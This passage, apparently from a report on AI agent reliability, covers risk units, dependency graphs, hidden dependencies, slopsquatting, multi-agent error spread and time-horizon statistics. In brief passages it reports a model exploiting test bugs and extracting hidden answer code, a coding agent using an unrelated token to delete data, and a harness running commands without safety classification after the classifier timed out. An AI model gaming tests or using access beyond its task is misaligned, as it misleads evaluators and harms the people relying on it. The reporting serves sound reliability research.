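Risk can be assessed over several units larger than a single call. A *session* here means one continuous period of use, which may include several requests and therefore several runs. A *deployment* is an agent's entire period of service in one organisation. The examples below are invented.

| Unit | A risk it captures | A risk it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that must succeed together | The agent books a flight, but the hotel booking fails | Both bookings succeed, but the agent emails the itinerary to a stranger |
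| Run | The agent reads private records early on and emails them out at the end | Twenty trips each stay under $900 but together exceed the company's monthly travel budget |
| Session | The agent puts salary data in a folder for one request, then shares the folder for the next | The agent saves a wrong seat preference that spoils a booking two months later |
| Deployment | Spending creeps over the monthly budget | One disastrous run disappears in an average over thousands of good ones |

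Database engineers have long grouped changes that must succeed together into *transactions*. When an agent carries out a group of actions, information must also pass correctly from one action to the next. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests this with workflows of several dependent actions, checking that each action uses the actual results of earlier ones. A hotel booking that goes through with the wrong arrival date would therefore fail the test.

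Few checks track a whole session, but *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a system that screens tool calls before they run, includes one that does. This check records the order of the actions in a session and looks for seven known dangerous sequences, while most of the system's other components judge each call separately. It can detect a harmful combination even if every action in it seems harmless, but only if someone has listed that combination in advance.

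A unit larger than the run is most clearly needed when a rule applies to a total. Lotfi and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital agent that speeds up several discharges, each medically justified, and thereby breaks a rule about observation time across patients. If the agent handles each patient in a separate run, no single run contains the violation.

Cong and colleagues audited a marketing agent deployed at an online retailer over four weeks. By the usual summary measures, the agent completed 92% of tasks, and 8% of workflows ended in a policy violation. But their measure of remaining risk was 61%, reflecting proposed final actions that would have violated policy given what had happened earlier in the workflow. In one case, the agent was about to send a draft containing internal pricing to an outside marketing platform. The 61% figure is so much higher than the 8% partly because it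 includes drafts that had not yet been sent, so it measures potential harm.

No single unit suits every risk, but a reasonable rule is to use the smallest one that contains every action and fact the safety condition refers to. For the traveller's $900 limit, that is the run, and for the company's monthly budget, it is the deployment. The PocketOS deletion happened in one run, but a review of that run alone would have missed much of the explanation. Crane had created the token earlier for another purpose, and Railway had already decided how its API would treat deletions and backups. A review of the whole deployment could have found both problems before the agent started.

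## Execution graphs and hidden dependencies

To find every action and fact that a safety condition involves, we need to know which steps relied on which. An *execution graph* is a diagram of a run in which arrows connect steps and the resources they use, such as files or booking records. An *execution edge* is an arrow that shows order, such as the agent holding a seat and then booking a hotel. A *dependency edge* is an arrow that shows reliance, such as a card charge using the fare that the agent had read three steps earlier.

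Execution edges can be read from any log that lists the steps in order. Dependency edges usually take work to identify, because logs rarely record what a step relied on. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) presents a method for drawing both kinds of edge in one graph and gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in the right order.

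### The Lisbon booking as a graph

The execution edges of the Lisbon run form a single chain from step 1 to step 6, but the dependency edges branch. Suppose the hold reserves the seat but not the price, and the airline raises the fare from $420 to $560 just after the agent places the hold. The agent doesn't read the fare page again.

| Step | Earlier results it used | After the fare rises to $560 |
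|---|---|---|
| 2. Hold the flight | Fare and date (step 1) | The seat is still on hold, but at a price the agent hasn't considered |
| 3. Book the hotel | Arrival date (step 2) | The date is right, but the $360 room now takes the total to $920 |
| 4. Charge the card | Fare (step 1), flight reference (step 2), hotel price and reference (step 3) | The $780 charge is wrong |
| 5. Email the confirmation | Flight details (step 2), hotel details (step 3), amount (step 4) | The dates are right and the amount is wrong |
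| 6. Save the preferences | Flight time and seat (step 2) | Still valid |

Someone with only the execution edges would have to recheck every step after the first. The dependency edges help only if each one is labelled with the fact it carries. Without labels, the edges lead from the fare to the hold and then to the saved preferences, which have nothing to do with the price.

The graph is also missing an edge from step 1 to step 3. The table has no arrow there because the agent's request to the hotel contained dates but no fare. But the model chose a $360 room because the $420 flight left $480 of the traveller's $900 budget. This dependency existed only in the model's choice of room, and it is why the trip is now over budget.

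### Observed, declared and inferred edges

Zhao grades each dependency edge by the evidence for it. An edge is *observed* if the log shows the access, as when a coding agent edits a file it opened earlier. It is *declared* if developers have added logging that records what each step reads and writes. Otherwise it is *inferred* from an assumption. The weakest assumption, called *full history*, is that every step used every earlier step. A run of n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 dependency edges. The Lisbon run would have 15, compared with 9 in the table. A run of 100 steps would have 4,950, and the graph would not help in deciding what to recheck.

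Even an observed edge shows only that two steps accessed the same thing, not that one relied on the other. In the τ-bench customer-service runs, the logs don't record which database reads the agent used when it made an important change, so Zhao linked each such change to all the earlier reads. In coding and web-browsing runs, he linked each use of a file or page to the most recent earlier use of it. For τ²-bench, he looked for identifiers that one step produced and a later step used, such as booking numbers. None of these rules would link the fare to the choice of hotel. Developers could declare that link, but only if they had thought to log the remaining budget.

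### Graphs planned in advance

Another approach is to write down the dependencies before the run starts. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use the ordinary loop, in which the model picks each step based on the text so far. If the agent in such a loop has to change some code before testing it, that dependency exists only in the model's input, and nothing in the harness stops the model from running the tests first.

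Wei proposes that the harness follow a fixed graph rather than a loop, starting each step only when the steps it depends on have finished. Independent steps can then run in parallel. In his example of fixing a bug, this takes 6 rounds instead of 11 turns of the loop. The proposal includes no experiments.

In *Atomic Task Graph*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea. Their system has a model break the task into single tool calls, with an edge wherever one call's output becomes another's input. When a call fails, the system repairs the affected part of the graph and keeps the results it has already checked. With Llama 3 8B, it completed 64% of the simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, compared with 3% for the same model in an ordinary loop.

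The graph alone can't explain the gain, because an older method that also plans with a graph completed only 21%. Part of the gain came from rehearsing the plan before acting, since results fell when Zhang and colleagues removed that stage. They built the system only on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which struggle to keep track of a long task, so the gain may be much smaller with current models.

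A planned graph contains only the dependencies that the planner thought of. Wei acknowledges that his example assumes the planner knows them all. The graph also shows only that a step has finished, not that its result is still true. In the Lisbon run, the harness would start the card charge as soon as the fare, hold and hotel steps were complete, even though the fare had changed. (A later section covers acting on stale information.)

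A graph recovered from the log can include dependencies that nobody planned, but it comes too late to prevent the first mistake. Comparing it with the planned graph can also be useful. At PocketOS, the comparison would have shown that the coding agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task.

### Does the shape of the graph predict failure?

If failed runs had a recognisable pattern of dependencies, a monitor could spot risky runs without analysing their content. Zhao looked for such a pattern in 3,114 recorded runs from six public sets, using only observed edges. He summarised each graph with four measures, all divided by the number of steps.

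| Measure | What it counts, before dividing by n | Lisbon run (n = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | All dependency edges | 9/6 = 1.5 |
| Depth | Edges in the longest chain of reliance | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 (steps 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5) |
| Blast | Later steps that rely directly on the most-used step | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 (the flight hold) |
| Audit | Earlier steps used by the step that draws on the most | 3/6 = 0.5 (the charge and the email) |

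A high blast score means that one mistake could directly affect much of the run, and a high audit score means that checking one step would involve going back over much of it.

An agent in trouble may keep trying, so the length of a run alone is often a clue that it failed. Zhao therefore first fitted a simple statistical model that predicted failure from *run size* (the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents), then added the four graph measures. The scores below are the chance that the statistical model rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

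| Runs | Models that produced them | Run size only | Plus recovered graph | Plus rewired graph | Plus simple chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service (660) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Kimi K2 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent, coding (600) | Llama-based models, 70B and 8B | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym, coding (376) | GPT-4o | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
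| OpenHands, coding (600) | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| τ²-bench, customer service (278) | Qwen3 235B | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| AgentRewardBench, web browsing (600) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

The recovered graph improved prediction on the first three sets but not on the others. Two of the three gains disappeared under closer checks. The 600 SWE-agent runs cover only 35 tasks, so the statistical model could do well by learning which tasks are hard. When Zhao used all runs of a given task either for fitting or for testing, the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. The SWE-Gym gain of 0.142 became a loss of 0.006 once the run-size model could use run length more flexibly. The τ-bench gain survived both checks, but it shrank to 0.028 when runs of the same task stayed together, and it might have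 been zero with a different sample of tasks.

Zhao also *preregistered* a test, meaning that he fixed the prediction and the analysis before seeing the results. He predicted that the recovered graph would do better than a rewired one in which each step relies on the same number of earlier steps, chosen at random. In a rewired Lisbon run, for instance, the saved preferences might rely on the hotel booking instead of the flight hold. The prediction failed, with an average difference of −0.0003 across the six sets and no reliable difference in any set after correction for multiple tests.

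The simple chain in the last column links each step to the one before it, so it contains no information about what the steps relied on. It still beat the recovered graph on three of the six sets.

The preregistered test, however, could show a difference only through depth and blast. Density and audit depend only on how many earlier steps each step relies on, which the rewiring doesn't change. Zhao also tried neural networks that read the whole graph, and these did better with the real edges in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the rewiring in those comparisons kept only the total number of edges, which made it easier to beat.

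Another test measured whether a pattern learned from five sets carried over to the sixth. Predictions from run size alone were worse than guessing on τ-bench and SWE-Gym, while predictions from the four graph measures alone were better than guessing on all six sets. This was the best result for the graph measures, but it depended on the type of statistical model. With a more flexible model, they were worse than guessing on four sets.

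This largely undermines the claim that a graph's shape predicts failure, at least for these measures and these fairly short runs. Dependencies may still matter, though. The Lisbon graph has the same shape whether the fare stays at $420 or rises to $560, because the same steps rely on the same earlier steps. Success depends on whether the value passed along one edge is still correct, and none of the four measures includes that. A dependency graph is better suited to working out what to recheck once a particular fact is in doubt.

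### Dependencies the log doesn't show

A graph recovered from a log can't be more complete than the log itself. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a missing dependency while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on security bugs. Some runs took tens of minutes longer than expected, although the same commands finished in under a second when the researchers ran them by hand.

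The cause was a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the harness used to classify the safety of every shell command before running it. The agent's main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers' network had no route to Haiku, so each request hung for about 120 seconds before the harness ran the command anyway, adding about an hour for every 30 commands.

The agent's transcript showed neither the second model nor the wait. Le and colleagues found both in the records of the gateway that carried their model requests, and fixed the problem with a little-known setting. The delays were worst on large projects, where agents run more commands, so the resulting timeouts could easily have been mistaken for a weakness of the main model. The commands had also run without the safety classification.

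A model provider's content filter can also be a hidden dependency. The Magentic-One crashes described in the first section come from Who&When, a public set of 184 failed runs that researchers use to test methods for finding which agent and step caused a failure. Wang and colleagues noticed the crashes while annotating some of the runs, then searched all 184 logs for the same error. The error had ended 45% of the Magentic-One runs (labelled "hand-crafted" in Who&When) but none of the 126 runs by the other system, in which a manager agent assembles a team for each task. They searched for fixed text, so these counts don't depend on a language model's judgement.

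In Who&When, 25 crashed runs ended with an answer no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the coordinator for 4 of these failures and other agents, mostly the one that browses the web, for the other 21. A method for finding the cause of failures could therefore score well by naming an agent as the cause when the provider had rejected a request.

#### Tools that change

An agent also depends on how its tools behave when it runs. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examines tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. GitHub's server can create a code repository from a request that gives only a name. Version 1.3 makes the repository public, and version 1.4 makes it private. If an operator goes back to version 1.3, a request like this that the agent prepared for version 1.4 will create a public repository. The agent can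 avoid this by explicitly asking for a private repository, which works with both versions.

Comparing the tools' published descriptions before each run would catch some changes, but a server's behaviour can change while its description stays the same. DBHub, a database tool, also behaved differently between releases. One release altered data even in read-only mode, while a later one rejected the same request.

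Tools change in many other ways. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) sorts the changes in MCP servers into 18 patterns, from a reworded description to the removal of a tool. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) points out that an agent also depends on the model version, the protocol and reusable packs of agent skills, all of which can change. A log can also contain a dependency that isn't real. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues software faults, including five in which a tool logged an operation as successful although it hadn't had the intended effect. A graph built from such a log would show later steps relying on a change that never happened.

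#### Packages that don't exist

Coding agents install software packages by name from public registries, and language models sometimes invent the names. Usually the installation fails and the agent gets an error message. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the same command succeeds and runs the attacker's code, an attack known as *slopsquatting*.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in its answers, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of its answers contained at least one invented name. Commercial models have improved little since 2024, when they invented an average of 5.2% of package names. Open models averaged 21.7% in 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2,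 the only open model in the new test, invented 4.8%.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this on a large scale. Within six months, people had registered only about 1% of the invented names, and the names that Churilov had accidentally made public were no more likely to be registered than the rest. Still, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed, and malware appeared under one more name after the test.

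These rates come from single answers. An agent that looks up a package before installing it may do better, but checking that the name exists is not enough, because a slopsquatted package does exist.

### When agents depend on other agents

In a multi-agent system, each agent relies on messages from others without necessarily seeing how they arrived at them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. The study ran 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, with the same total budget of model output for every arrangement. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

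| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Average success | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Separately; their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | By discussing the task with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | Through a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator and direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

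The last column estimates the extra computation caused by failures of coordination, based on the amount of text in the logs. A score of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails on 53% of tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give a ratio of 1.2 for independent agents and about 1.0 for the other arrangements. The amplification score did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency.

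Whether using several agents helped depended on how the steps of the task relied on each other. On financial analysis, where agents can examine news, company filings and operations separately, a centralized team scored 81% higher than a single agent. On crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, where each action builds on the last, all four multi-agent arrangements scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. Splitting such a task makes the agents depend on each other's work, and they use their budget on messages.

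A coordinator can stop errors or spread them. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, it checked the other agents' work, and the centralized arrangement had the lowest amplification score of the four. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), by contrast, found that errors quickly reached the whole system when agents communicated through a hub, and built up more slowly when they talked directly. Its mathematical model treats an error like an infection. In the early stages, an error spreads if

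βρ(A) > δ,

where β is the rate at which errors pass along a link, ρ(A) is a number that rises with how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the rate at which agents recover from errors. A hub that checks what it receives lowers β, while one that simply forwards messages gives every error a short route to every agent.

Delays can also pass between agents. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) added a single one-second delay to runs of ChatDev, a team of agents that designs, writes and tests software. They ran each of 30 tasks five times per condition. *Amplification* here is the extra running time divided by the length of the delay.

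| System | Where the delay was | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | First model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | First model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

A one-second message delay was therefore followed by almost a minute of extra running time on average. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small disturbance spreading through many later interactions. The medians are much lower than the means, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average increase.

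It is also unclear how a one-second delay would have caused the 59-second difference. The delay does not change the text that a model receives, and it should add only about one second unless it triggers a timeout or a retry. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, because ChatDev's agents may exchange more messages in one run than in another even without an injected fault. Estimating the delay's effect would require knowing how much running times vary between runs without it.

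### Common causes

Dependencies that several steps share can defeat backup plans. Suppose the harness looks up hotel prices and makes up to three attempts, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the attempts fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of the failures come from an outage at the hotel's booking service, which lasts long enough to affect all three attempts. The chance of an outage is 5%. For each attempt to have the same 10% chance of failing overall, it must fail about 5.3% of the time when there is no outage, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that all three fail is then

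0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is 50 times the first figure, although each attempt is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Even a hundred more attempts during the outage would leave the chance of total failure at 5%.

Replacing one attempt helps more. If the third attempt goes to a different booking service that also fails 10% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three attempts fail drops to about 0.5%. That is the chance that both attempts at the first service fail, about 5.3%, multiplied by 10%. The calculation no longer holds if both services get their prices from the same supplier or run in the same data centre, because an outage there would stop both. The agent's log may contain only two unrelated names, with no record of the shared dependency.

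The same reasoning applies when a harness retries a rejected model call. A content filter that has blocked a request may well block an identical one, so three attempts could be little better than one. Sending the request to another model helps only if a different filter checks it. Failure counts can also hide a shared cause. The 26 crashed Magentic-One runs all hit the same crash, so one fix might have let all of them continue, but a table of results shows them as 26 separate failures.

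## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose a task needs n steps, and each step succeeds with probability p however the others turn out. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right succeeds in only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of runs that take 20 steps. If it gets 99% right, it succeeds in 82%.

Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives the length at which success falls to one half:

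n = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small error rates, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long.

| Success per step | 6 steps (the Lisbon booking) | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 0.6% | About 14 steps |
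| 99% | 94% | 82% | 37% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | About 693 steps |

Measuring an agent's error rate by testing single steps takes many tests. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 test steps without an error, in which case testers could easily mistake it for an agent with a 0.1% error rate. On 100-step tasks, the first agent would fail about 63% of the time and the second about 10%.

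### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that they are equally difficult, that nothing repairs an error, and that every step is necessary. Real agents break all four assumptions, and some of these violations make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

Shared causes, such as the outages in the previous section, concentrate errors in a few runs and leave the others clean, which makes pⁿ too low an estimate of the success rate. Errors that cause more errors lower the success rate only if the run can recover, because otherwise the first error has already ruined it. The relevant p is therefore the chance that a step succeeds when all the earlier ones have.

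When some steps in a run are harder than others, pⁿ is too optimistic. If 19 steps have a 99% chance of success and one has a 50% chance, the average is 96.55%, and 0.9655²⁰ is about 50%. The run's actual chance of success is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 41%. Differences between tasks make pⁿ too pessimistic, as with the steady and erratic booking agents, and much of the dispute described below is about this.

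Not every step is necessary. The Lisbon traveller still gets the trip if the agent fails to save the seat preferences in step 6. If each step has a 95% chance of success, counting only the five necessary steps raises the overall chance from 74% to 77%. But an unnecessary step can still do damage, for example if the agent cancels another booking while tidying up.

The number of steps can also grow when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues warned that a task of twenty operations could grow to eighty this way. For an agent with 99% success per step, that would lower the chance of success from 82% to 45%.

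### How recovery changes the sum

Let e be the error rate per step and r the share of errors that the agent or harness catches and fully repairs. The effective error rate is

e × (1 − r).

If a model makes an error on 5% of steps and repairs 80% of those errors, the rate of unrepaired errors is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1% per step. The success rate over 20 steps is then 82%, compared with 36% without repair. This is the same improvement as if the model made one fifth as many errors and repaired none.

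To repair an error, an agent must both notice it and fix it. Suppose an agent makes errors on 5% of steps, notices 90% of them and can fix only half of those it notices. It repairs 45% of its errors, which leaves an effective error rate of 2.75% per step and a 57% chance of completing 20 steps.

The errors that remain are also unlikely to be a random sample. A rejected payment produces an error message, so it's easy to catch, while a seat held for the wrong day looks like any other successful booking. If the model that misread the date also does the checking, it may misread the date again. An 80% repair rate measured mostly on rejected payments would then be far too high an estimate for wrong dates.

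### Measuring the length of a task in human time

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, since one agent may need thirty tool calls for a task that another finishes in three. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

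To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

S(t) is the chance of success on tasks that take a human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon refers to human working time, not the agent's, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them at the same time.

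The table shows that the figures from 2025 are now out of date. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from METR. Those for the two Claude Opus models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's report on the November update. METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

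| Model | When METR measured it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

In March 2025, the horizon of the best models was doubling every seven months. According to Faisal, it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

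The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimated rather than measured. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

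Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which it cheated.

Horizons on everyday work are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that Google and OpenAI published about their staff's use of AI. He estimated the horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His estimates from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because he had to convert from another index of AI capability, and because a few impossible tasks would sharply lower an 80% horizon. But OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse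 on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

### Does the failure rate stay the same during a task?

METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who needs that level of reliability has to estimate the horizon from the curve of success rate against task length.

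Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest shape. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human time, given that nothing has failed so far. If it is constant, then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

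On this hypothesis, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The hypothesis also explained why the two horizons were doubling at almost the same rate. It fitted the data about as well as METR's curve did, using one adjustable number instead of two.

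The predicted 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the predicted 99.9% horizon is 1/693. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would complete 99% of tasks that take about 35 minutes. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months to reach 40 hours.

Human success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant half-life predicts. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

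In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the *Weibull* curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. In February, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this was evidence against his own hypothesis. Most models had a k of about 0.6, and humans had 0.37. The models' k had changed little over the years, so newer models had improved by failing less at every stage of a task.

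The table compares two agents with the same 40-hour horizon, one with a constant hazard rate and one with a k of 0.6.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 93% | 84% |
| Success on 160-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

A declining hazard therefore helps on very long tasks but makes near-certainty harder to reach on short ones. The 99% figure is especially unreliable. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord concluded that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

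The shape also matters when developers divide up work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task, and developers split it into two 20-hour tasks and start the agent afresh on the second. If k is 0.6, the restart returns the agent to the part of the curve where the failure rate is highest, and the chance of completing both halves falls to 40%. If k is 2, the chance rises to 71%.

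### Why one curve can't show that the failure rate declines

A curve of success against task length compares different tasks. The eight-hour tasks aren't longer versions of the one-hour tasks, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this alone can account for the apparent decline.

In an invented example, half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard rate is constant within each group.

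| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 59% | 2% | 31% | 21% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 17% |

The agent's chance of failing in any given hour is constant, at 16% on an easy task and 75% on a hard one. The average failure rate across both kinds of task still falls over time, which makes the agent appear to become safer as it goes on. The average falls because hard tasks contribute almost no successes beyond the first two hours, so the rest of the curve describes the easy ones.

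Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao showed that a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can exactly reproduce METR's curve if its β is 1 or less, and any Weibull curve if its k is 1 or less. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on tasks of mixed difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a k of 0.53, which would normally suggest that the hazard rate declines steeply.

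Zhao's more general result allows the hazard rate to change within a task. Suppose task i has its own difficulty Zᵢ, and the agent completes it with probability

pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ (t/s)^k).

The k in this formula describes what happens within a task, whereas Hamilton's k describes the average over many tasks. If the average curve has a k of 0.6, the k within each task must be at least 0.6, but it could be any higher number, such as 1 or 2, depending on how difficulty varies across tasks. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, because all these values can produce exactly the same average curve.

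Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

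### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task helps to separate the two explanations. If both runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is pᵢ². In Zhao's formula, squaring doubles the exponent:

pᵢ² = exp(−2Zᵢ (t/s)^k) = exp(−Zᵢ (2^(1/k) t/s)^k).

The last expression is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over tasks, pass^2 at one length should therefore equal the ordinary success rate at 2^(1/k) times that length.

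With a constant hazard rate (k = 1), succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task, and the example above confirms this. Both runs of a one-hour task succeed 71% of the time if the task is easy and 6% if it is hard. The average is 38%, which matches the table's figure for two hours. If all one-hour tasks had been equally difficult, both runs would have succeeded only 30% of the time.

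Zhao applied this method to two sets of METR's data, of about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. The main analyses gave no evidence that the hazard rate declines within tasks, and several suggested that it rises for the models with the longest horizons. In the older set, all five of these models, including o3 and GPT-5, had a k clearly above 1 even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer set, nine out of ten had a k clearly above 1 in the main analysis, which used all pairs of runs. But when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten did.

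These estimates assume that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that runs of the same task are independent. If the same server problem affected several runs, their results would agree more often and the estimate of k would be too high. Comparing batches reduces this risk, but it would not detect a problem that lasted across batches.

### The same first steps in a longer task

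Any claim about how the failure rate changes *within* a task also depends on what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. METR's data can't confirm this because they include only the outcome of each run, and no task appears at two lengths.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of three-step bookings and 60% of six-step bookings. On the six-step bookings, it may still get through the first three steps 90% of the time, but then get through the last three only 67% of the time (0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.6), which would mean the failure rate rises during the task. Or the longer request may make every step harder, so that the agent gets through each half 77% of the time (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.6). Both explanations produce the same completion rate, so telling them apart requires a check after step three.

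Zhao proved that whenever success on each task would fall as the task got longer, a model that satisfies the prefix assumption can reproduce the final results exactly, even if the assumption is false. No statistical method that uses only final results can then detect that the assumption is false.

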